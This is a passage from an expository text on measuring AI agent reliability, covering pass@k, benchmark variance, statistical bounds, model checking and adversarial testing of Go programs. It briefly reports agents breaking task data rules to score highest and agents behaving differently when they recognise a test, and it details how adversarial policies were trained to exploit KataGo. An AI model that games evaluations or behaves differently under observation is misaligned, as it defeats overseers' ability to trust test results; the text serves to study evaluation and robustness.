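Claude Opus 5 leads Qwen3.8-27B by 15 points on a single attempt and by 37 points on pass^20, the rate of succeeding on 20 attempts in a row. Yet Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Li and colleagues used plug-in estimates for pass^20, so the true pass^20 values are probably somewhat lower.

The shop from the earlier example, which wants an agent to handle refunds, would learn more from the last column than from the mean. It would also want to know which requests the agent fails. The shop can send requests that fail every time to its staff, but if every request fails now and then, someone has to check them all.

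### Repeating a whole benchmark

Many published scores for coding agents come from a single run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) examined how much such scores depend on luck. They tested twelve agents, one for each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each agent ten times on the 500 software problems in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark, for 60,000 runs in total.

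Each agent thus received ten scores, and its developers might have published any one of them. The highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. A new version that scores two or three points higher on a single pass through the benchmark may therefore be no better than the old one.

Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token and every run should in theory be the same. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up a calculation and which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and ended with a patch in the wrong place, while the second searched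 a whole directory and solved the problem.

Temperature 0 may also produce a worse agent. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0, a gap too large to be noise. Testers who lower the temperature to make results more repeatable may therefore measure a different agent from the one people use.

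With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview had a mean success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 problems had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. So it solved some problems nearly every time and almost never solved many others. For more than a third of the problems, its five attempts included both successes and failures.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that testers need about nine passes through the benchmark with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of two points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per agent.

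*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examined how much results vary on a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each attempt was scored on how well the finished program predicted, and each of six combinations of harness and model made 52 attempts. Scores from attempts by the same combination typically differed by more than the gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. When two combinations were compared using three attempts each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

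A few attempts were still enough to get a better program, because a user can keep the best of three without knowing which agent is best on average. However, 10 of the 312 attempts broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. A user therefore needs to check for cheating before picking the best attempt.

Pass@k has a similar weakness, because it counts a task as solved if any one of k runs passes, so a single scoring error can make a failed task count as solved. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed runs, an agent that never completes the task will appear to have a pass@100 of 63%.

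### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent recognises its own failures, or how much damage those failures do. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat these as separate parts of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues adapted the idea to AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and defined twelve measures in four groups. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, which involve web pages and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

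| Group | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Results varied between runs for all models, and agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats | Most models coped with failing tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
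| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it separated successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The measure of consistent results gives each task a score of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of successful runs, and averages the scores over the tasks. With five runs per task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is separate from ability. Having only five runs also inflates the score of an agent that succeeds half the time, which should be 0 but is 0.2 on average.

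Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 48% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average would hide serious harm that an agent does only 1% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs.

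One could argue that inconsistency will disappear as agents improve, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with no failures, but reply that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. The results from *cua-speedrun* partly support the argument. By the same consistency formula, GPT-6 Astra would score 0.97 on those 50 computer tasks. Six of the tasks count as consistent because the model always failed them, and it may be less steady on open-ended research. Still, the results show that the low consistency Rabanser and colleagues found is not a fixed property of language-model agents.

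The study was also limited to one harness per benchmark and left out deliberate attacks. It set the temperature to 0 where the models allowed it, so the same agents may be less consistent at the temperatures people normally use.

### "Some" and "every" in two senses

Pass@k measures whether some run succeeds, and pass^k whether every run does. The runs are repeated draws from one policy in one setting. The logic of strategic ability also uses "some" and "every", but applies them to strategies and the other parties' replies.

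The two-door game shows how much the notions can differ. In the first three rows of the table, the lock is visible and the keeper always locks the left door. The last row describes the simultaneous game with the 62% agent.

| What the agent does | pass@10 | pass^10 | Does a strategy exist that always wins? | Does the agent's own policy always win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the door without the lock | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
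| Always tries right | 100% | 100% | Yes | No |
| Tries the door with the lock | 0% | 0% | Yes | No |
| Tries left with probability 0.7 | 99.99% | 0.8% | No | No |

An agent can therefore have a pass@k close to 100% without having a winning strategy, or a pass@k of zero despite having one. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any agent whose success probability is above zero, including UNIFORM, the program that picks its words at random. Pass^k can be 100% for an agent that would lose every run against a different keeper.

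Only weak connections between the results of repeated runs and strategic ability are certain. An agent whose policy always wins has a pass^k of 100% in every setting. A pass@k above zero implies the "collaborative possibility" of Alur and colleagues, because a single success is enough to imply it.

Pass@k is also weak evidence of what the same model could do after more training, because training changes the policy. Milletarì and Kundu stress that it neither predicts nor limits later performance. They compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on tasks like those of Li and colleagues. Its mean success rate rose in all five business areas while its pass@20 hardly changed. In support for a bank's staff, for example, the mean rose from 48% to 62%. In this case the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

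Even within one setting, the formulas hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose the agent always tries left and can't see the lock. Its success rate is 50% whether the keeper tosses a coin before each run or tosses once in the morning and leaves the lock in place all day. If the keeper tosses before each run, the agent wins three runs in a row with probability 12.5%. If the keeper tosses once, the agent wins either every run that day or none, so it wins three in a row with probability 50%. An attacker's repeated attempts may also be linked. A defence that stops the first attempt will often stop the second, and a defender who notices the first may strengthen the defence before the next.

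Varying the other party's behaviour brings a test a little closer to the logician's standard, which requires a strategy to succeed against every possible behaviour. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a language model played the customer and varied its wording from run to run, but it had instructions to stay patient, keep to its goal and never invent facts. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated customers different personalities, and on one task the agent's success rate was 50% with some and 100% with others. They ran only 19 simulations over five tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. A shop could repeat either test with many more kinds of customer and average the results, but the success rate would still cover only the kinds it had thought to simulate.

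## What finite testing can guarantee

A shop that has watched an agent handle a hundred refund requests without a mistake still doesn't know the agent's failure rate. It could be zero, but it could also be 2%, because an agent with that rate would have a flawless run of a hundred requests about 13% of the time. A 10% rate is much less plausible. Without knowing how the agent works, testers can calculate which failure rates such a record rules out.

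### A hundred successes in a row

Let *f* be the agent's failure rate. If the runs are independent, the agent completes *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability falls as *f* rises. At 95% confidence, testers rule out every failure rate that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the solution of

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is *f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

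For *n* = 100, *f* is 0.0295, or about 3%. 3/*n* is a good approximation of *f* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed to support a given reliability.

| Reliability to support | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy therefore support a success rate of at least 78% in that setting. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error goes to excluding lower success rates, whereas the intervals for estimated rates split it between both ends.

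Testers who want to allow for one failure need 473 runs instead of 299 to support 99% reliability, and they must choose the longer test before they start. If they restart the count after every failure, even a poor agent will eventually produce 299 successes in a row. An agent with a 98% success rate would need about 21,000 runs on average to do so.

An agent that fails more than 3% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing a hundred runs without a failure. This doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good, because if a laboratory tests only bad agents, every agent that passes is bad.

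### What the bound assumes

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the individual runs, so it requires the runs to be independent. If the keeper sets the lock only once a day, 299 wins in one day may provide no more evidence than a single win. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed.

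The agent's policy must also stay the same, but it may change if the agent keeps adding to a file of notes from run to run. After any change to the agent, earlier successes count only if the testers have some reason to think it has not become worse.

Conditions have to come up as often in testing as they will in use. Suppose 299 successes support 99% reliability, but the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 5% of the shop's business. The agent might fail on all of those requests, so the shop can rely only on a failure rate below about 6%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

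Finally, a test has to recognise failures, but graders can make mistakes, including language models that judge another model's answers. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), people first check a small sample of the grader's verdicts to estimate its error rates. The test's pass mark then allows for those errors and for the uncertainty in estimating them.

### Estimating a rate to within one point

The zero-failure bound is useful only for agents that hardly ever fail. To estimate any success rate *p* to within a margin ε, testers can use an inequality that Masashi Okamoto proved for success counts in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding generalised in 1963. Let *p̂* be the share of successes in *n* independent runs. The proof has five steps:

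1. For any positive number *s*, *p̂* exceeds *p* by at least ε exactly when e<sup>*sn*(*p̂* − *p*)</sup> is at least e<sup>*sn*ε</sup>.
2. A quantity that is never negative and has mean *m* reaches a level *L* with probability at most *m*/*L*. The probability in step 1 is therefore at most the mean of e<sup>*sn*(*p̂* − *p*)</sup> divided by e<sup>*sn*ε</sup>.
3. Because the runs are independent, this mean is a product of *n* factors, one for each run. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e<sup>*s*²/8</sup>, whatever *p* is.
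4. The probability is therefore at most e<sup>*ns*²/8 − *sn*ε</sup>. The best choice of *s* is 4ε, which gives e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.
5. The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so *p̂* misses *p* by ε or more with probability at most 2e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.

If testers accept an error probability of δ, they need

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 runs and a margin of one point takes 18,445. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

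The formula has to work even for an agent that succeeds half the time, whose results vary most. It also requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which gave 0.44 to 0.975 for 8 successes in 10. With that interval, about 9,700 runs are enough for a margin of one percentage point.

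### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A tester who planned 299 runs and sees four failures in the first ten has no reason to continue. In a sequential test, when to stop depends on the results so far. The classic example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible failure rates.

Suppose the shop would accept an agent that fails 1% of the time and reject one that fails 10% of the time. The tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, because a success is 1.1 times as probable for the 1% agent as for the 10% agent. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The tester accepts the agent if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/20.

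An agent that never fails passes after 32 runs. Two failures in the first 18 runs lead to rejection. An agent that fails once early on needs 56 successes to pass. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 72% chance of passing after 32 runs, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs needs 61 to keep both kinds of error below 5%.

The bad agent rarely passes because its score does not rise on average. Each run multiplies the score by an average of 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A positive score that starts at 1 and stays level on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test lasts. The same argument, applied to the reciprocal of the score, limits the chance of rejecting the good agent.

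Testers can't get this protection by calculating an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stopping when they like the result. Each interval could be wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tester who uses the usual kinds of interval at high confidence levels and carries on indefinitely can be certain of seeing one that excludes the true rate.

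A confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any point, for any reason, and still have a valid interval. It provides an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate, however many runs there are. Each one is somewhat wider than an ordinary confidence interval for the same number of runs.

Researchers have begun to use sequential methods with language models. A common way to get better answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, provide a stopping rule that certifies, with a chosen error probability, that an answer is the model's most frequent one. They stress that this does not certify that the answer is correct.

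### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible number of test runs could show they are reliable enough. The usual example is civil aircraft, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight should be 10<sup>−9</sup>. Such a system would fail about once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average, so testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

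Software improves during testing because programmers fix each fault they find, and statistical models can extrapolate this improvement. Butler and Finelli did so for a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The remaining faults are the rare ones, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability by less.

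Another reply is to run the tests faster than real time. That can work for a system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, for which Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so this approach would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by treating the failure rate as something about which an observer has beliefs. If the observer begins with no knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least *t* more hours without one is

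*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before there is an even chance of another billion.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their main argument and maintained it, but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. How strong a claim testing can support depends on the system and the testers' resources. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides which results are correct had become more important.

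These limits matter for AI agents even at much less extreme failure rates. To support a claim that an agent does serious damage at most once in 100,000 runs, testers would need about 300,000 runs with no serious damage. If each run takes an hour, that is 34 years of computing, though testers can do many runs at once.

### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results, which can reduce the number of tests needed. But a prior distribution chosen for mathematical convenience may encode more confidence than the evidence justifies.

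Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only one belief, for example "I am 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver." Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method picks the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

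Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favourable beliefs place probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

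American drivers were involved in about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a fatality before we can claim, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe.

| Belief before the test | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| None (zero-failure bound) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 69 million |
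| 10% confident that the goal is met | 476 million |

By the same formula, an evaluator who starts out 90% confident that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs needs 76 consecutive successes to support 99% reliability with 95% confidence, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 517. That 95% is the probability that the agent is at least 99% reliable, given the evaluator's initial beliefs and the test results, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable with the 299 runs required by the zero-failure bound.

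The reply works only if the prior confidence has a sound basis. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars with a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning parts. They also show that no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't distinguish between rates below ε. Littlewood and Strigini had made a related point about development methods. If a method has succeeded in all of ten earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected probability of success in the next one is 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low to replace testing when the product must almost never fail.

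Poor records can also undermine the method's conservatism. A self-driving car's safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and some logs record only that a failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assessors who try to use such logs conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Agent evaluators lose the same kind of detail when they record only a pass or fail for each run.

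### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a run of a system has a required property, without working through all the system's states. A program simulates random runs from a model of the system, checks each run for the property, and calculates an interval for the probability. The aim is a probably approximately correct (PAC) result, which lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

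In its basic form, the method requires that chance determine everything the parties do. To apply it to the two-door game, we fix one policy for the agent and one for the keeper, so the result supports a rate claim about that pair of policies.

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it keeps its stated confidence whatever the true probability is, and they found that many existing tools are not sound. The textbook 95% Wald interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rate. If an agent with a 95% success rate makes ten runs, this interval contains the true rate only about 40% of the time, because the most common result is ten successes, which gives an interval of zero width at 100%.

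| Method | Sound? |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding or Okamoto bound | Yes, but it needs more runs than necessary |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | Yes, and Budde and colleagues recommend it |
| Wilson interval with continuity correction | Disputed |
| Wald interval and ordinary Wilson interval | No, coverage is too low for some success rates |
| Recalculating a fixed-size interval until it is narrow enough | No |

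The disputed entry is the corrected Wilson interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) list it among the sound methods in *What Are the Odds?*. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, report that its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when the probability is close to 0 or 1. This affects evaluators of reliable agents, because such agents succeed with probability close to 1.

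Simulated runs are fast for most systems but slow for language models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a small simulated society. Twenty simulations took about 2 seconds with ordinary program rules and 8,917 seconds when a language model controlled one member of the society. At that speed, the 18,445 runs that the Hoeffding bound requires would take 95 days on the same machine.

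### From one policy to every strategy

Logicians' claims about ability cover all the strategies in a game. Testers can extend statistical model checking to such claims if they can choose the actions themselves. In a Markov decision process, one party chooses an action in each state, and chance determines the next state with fixed probabilities. A stochastic game has two parties with opposite aims, and each state is assigned to one of them, who chooses the action there.

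*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an algorithm for both. It estimates the value of the game, the highest probability of reaching the goal that one player can guarantee whatever strategy the other uses. The algorithm covers games in which players take turns and see the current state, so it applies to the visible-lock game but not to the simultaneous or hidden-lock versions.

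The algorithm never learns the exact probabilities. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value as follows:

1. Simulate runs and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Subtract a safety margin from each observed frequency. For an action tried *n* times, the margin is √(ln(1/δ′)/(2*n*)), where δ′ is the share of the total error probability assigned to that estimate.
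3. The reduced frequencies add up to less than 1. For the lower bound, treat the missing probability as certain failure. For the upper bound, treat it as certain success.
4. Work backwards from the goal. In each of the agent's states, take the action with the highest bound, and in each of the keeper's states, the action with the lowest.
5. If the bounds at the start are too far apart, simulate more runs, favouring the actions that now look best, and calculate again. Each round gets half the error probability of the one before, so the total stays below δ.

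Suppose the doors in the visible-lock game sometimes stick, so an unlocked door opens only with some unknown probability. The testers try each unlocked door 500 times and divide a 5% error probability among the four unknown chances of opening or sticking, which gives a safety margin of 0.066.

| Keeper's move | Agent's best reply | Times the door opened | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
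| Lock left | Try right | 450 of 500 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Lock right | Try left | 400 of 500 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The keeper wants the agent to fail, so it takes the lower figure in each column. With 95% confidence, the value of the game, which assumes the agent uses its best available strategy, lies between 0.73 and 0.87. To assess the agent's own policy, testers would have to fix that policy and let only the keeper's actions vary.

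When a run might never end, no finite number of failed attempts can show whether the agent will eventually succeed. Suppose the agent can keep trying a door that has stuck 299 times. If each try has any chance of opening the door, the agent will eventually get through with probability 1. Otherwise the probability is 0, but 299 failures, or any other finite number, could occur in either case.

Ashok and colleagues therefore assume that the testers know a number *p*<sub>min</sub> such that every possible transition has at least that probability. The chance of missing a possible transition in *n* attempts is then at most (1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is the zero-failure bound again. If *p*<sub>min</sub> is 1%, then 299 failed attempts to open a door are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it will never open. If *p*<sub>min</sub> is one in a million, the testers need about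 three million attempts.

The same issue affects the upper bound. If two states lead to each other, each can keep an upper bound of 1 only because the other has one. Once the algorithm has enough evidence that it has found such a loop, it lowers these bounds to the best result the agent could get by leaving the loop. If it has missed a way out, the reduced bounds could be wrong.

The testers must also be able to make the keeper try its actions. Ashok and colleagues assume either that the testers choose the opponent's actions or that the opponent "plays fairly". Otherwise the opponent could hold back its best strategy. If the keeper never locked the right door during the test, the testers would have no data on how often the left one sticks.

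Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for up to 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, the largest with about 83,000 states. When given only *p*<sub>min</sub>, it brought the bounds to within 0.1 of each other on 6 problems and produced no useful bounds on 5. When it was also given the number of next states each action could lead to, it reached that precision on 14 problems within six minutes and found the exact value on 8 of them. An earlier method with similar guarantees would have needed at least 10<sup>17</sup> steps on each problem before its first update.

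Meggendorfer and colleagues later saved many samples by identifying probabilities that can't affect the answer and not estimating them. Kueffner and colleagues then found that most algorithms of this type for Markov decision processes reuse the whole error probability in every round, which invalidates their proofs. The 2019 method avoids this mistake, although its original program had a bug in how it divided the error probability. Kueffner and colleagues' program, which uses confidence sequences, needed on average about a fiftieth as many samples as a corrected version of the 2019 program.

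### Language-model agents in open environments

These algorithms learn by trying the same action in the same state many times, but an agent that works with text rarely sees the same history twice. After a single observation, the safety margin in step 2 is greater than 1, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

Other conditions for a guarantee fail as well. Nobody can give a minimum probability for each thing a website or a colleague might do. Testers can't make a company's security team try every possible response, and the team will learn from each attack, so the probabilities of its responses change. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in use, and then a thousand independent test runs give a precise estimate of its success rate in tests but not in use.

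Researchers have tried to recover some guarantees by using a simplified model of the agent's world. *ProbGuard* (2025) fits a Markov model whose states record only the facts that matter for a safety rule, such as whether the agent has logged in. It collects runs until the estimated probabilities meet a PAC (probably approximately correct) standard, then uses the model to predict violations. The guarantee applies to the simplified model, whose predictions can still be wrong if its states leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour.

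*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) instead checks only language models whose choices depend solely on the current state of a task, so that a model checker can treat those choices as an ordinary memoryless policy. This avoids the problem of endlessly new histories but excludes agents that rely on a conversation or notes. Such work is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, found only one study within its scope, *ProbGuard*, that treated safety as a matter of probability.

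A more modest approach is to certify an agent for one kind of task. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) asks a model the same questions repeatedly and compares its most frequent answers with known correct ones. Across five benchmarks and five models, the certified reliability levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%, and a sequential stopping rule halved the cost. Like the zero-failure bound, each level applies only to future questions that resemble those tested.

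Testing can also continue after release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that guarantees should remain valid when interactions depend on one another and users adapt to the system, and that operators should keep checking whether its behaviour has changed. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a deployed model on its own stream of cases. The model acts only on cases where its confidence score passes a certified threshold, and the running test limits the error rate among those cases at every moment.

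Such a test requires knowing which actions were mistakes. A shop can check a refund against its accounts within days, but if an agent's mistake is discovered only months later, the running test will have counted it as a success until then.

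## Performance against the opponents met and against all opponents

A shop that counts its agent's refund mistakes learns how well the agent handles the customers who happen to come. A fraudster can try several stories and then keep using whichever one the agent believed. The agent's success rate with ordinary customers is weak evidence of how often such a fraudster will fool it.

### Best response and exploitability

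If the keeper in the simultaneous two-door game locks the left door in 90% of runs, an agent that always tries the right door wins 90% of the time, and no other strategy would do better against this keeper. But if the keeper switches to always locking the right door, the agent loses every run.

A best response to a strategy is a strategy that does as well as possible against it. "Always try right" is a best response to the keeper who locks left 90% of the time. The keeper's best response to "always try right" is "always lock right". An agent's worst-case value is its success rate against the keeper's best response, so the worst-case value of "always try right" is 0.

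The value of the game is the most that any strategy can guarantee. Here it is 1/2, which the agent gets by tossing a coin. The exploitability of a policy is the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case value. This is what an opponent gains by playing a best response.

| Agent's policy | Success rate when the keeper locks left 90% of the time | Worst-case value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
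| Always tries right | 90% | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tries left with probability 0.7 | 34% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent with the best record against this keeper has the lowest worst-case value. That matters only if the keeper might change its habits. If it never does, tossing a coin lowers the agent's success rate by 40 percentage points and gives it protection it doesn't need.

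In such a small game, testers can estimate the worst case from ordinary runs if they record the moves. Suppose the agent tries the right-hand door in all 100 runs. By the zero-failure bound, the probability that it tries left is below 3%, with 95% confidence. Against a keeper who always locks right, the agent wins only by trying left, so its worst-case value is also below 3%. A tester who recorded only the results, about 90 wins and 10 losses, could not work this out.

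### Searching for a strong opponent

In larger games, testers can't find the best response just by looking at the record, so they have to search for it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains why ordinary methods can do this. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player is the only one making decisions, so finding the best response is a single-agent problem. Testers can therefore train an opponent with any single-agent learning algorithm.

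Such a search can set an upper limit on the policy's worst-case value, but not a lower one. If testers find an opponent that holds the policy to a 10% success rate, the policy's worst-case value is at most 10%, apart from sampling error. The value could still be zero even if the policy beats every opponent they find. At most, a failed search suggests that someone with the same method and a similar budget would also fail.

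*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a search of this kind. Researchers froze policies for a two-player game and trained an exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiters succeeded in 88% to 97% of games, even against policies from two training methods that use a population of opponents to make policies more robust.

Testers also need new runs to measure how strong the opponent is. If they try 50 opponents and choose the one with the best record, that record is probably partly due to luck.

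### KataGo and its adversaries

The best-known search of this kind concerns KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself. Self-play might be expected to remove weaknesses, since the program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo:

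1. The adversary began as a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When planning ahead, it asked KataGo's network how KataGo would reply. The researchers allowed it to run the network but not to see its internal weights.
3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions that searched further ahead.

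The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass in such positions, and again trained an adversary against it.

The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. If the players take the black stones equally often, a perfect player wins at least half the games on average. KataGo won less than 3% with the smaller search, so its exploitability there was at least about 0.47.

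Yet amateurs could beat both adversaries. The adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats top professionals, but those professionals would easily beat the adversaries. No ranking by general strength can represent all three results. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They measured search in "visits", the number of positions the program examines before each move.

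| Defence | Result against earlier adversaries | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the ring attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits to a new trick. A later version lost 56% at 65,536 visits to a larger ring |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | Lost only a few percent of games | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one adversary and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
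| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defended programs did well against the opponents they had met, so testers who used only those opponents would have called the defences a success. The new attacks were often only slight variations on earlier ones. Humans could hardly tell some of the rings apart, and had no more trouble defending against one than another.

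The second defence also shows that a failed search for an attack can make a defender look safer than it is. One new adversary won only 4% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits, after 1,401 GPU-days of computing. The other won 42% even when the defender searched 16 times as many positions.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if someone finds a way to generate attacks with less computing.

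Ju, Wu and colleagues later changed the network again. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they combined transformer blocks, which can relate distant parts of the board, with the usual blocks for local patterns. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But these games test only a fixed attack, and the programs in the 2024 study had also coped with old attacks before they lost to new ones.

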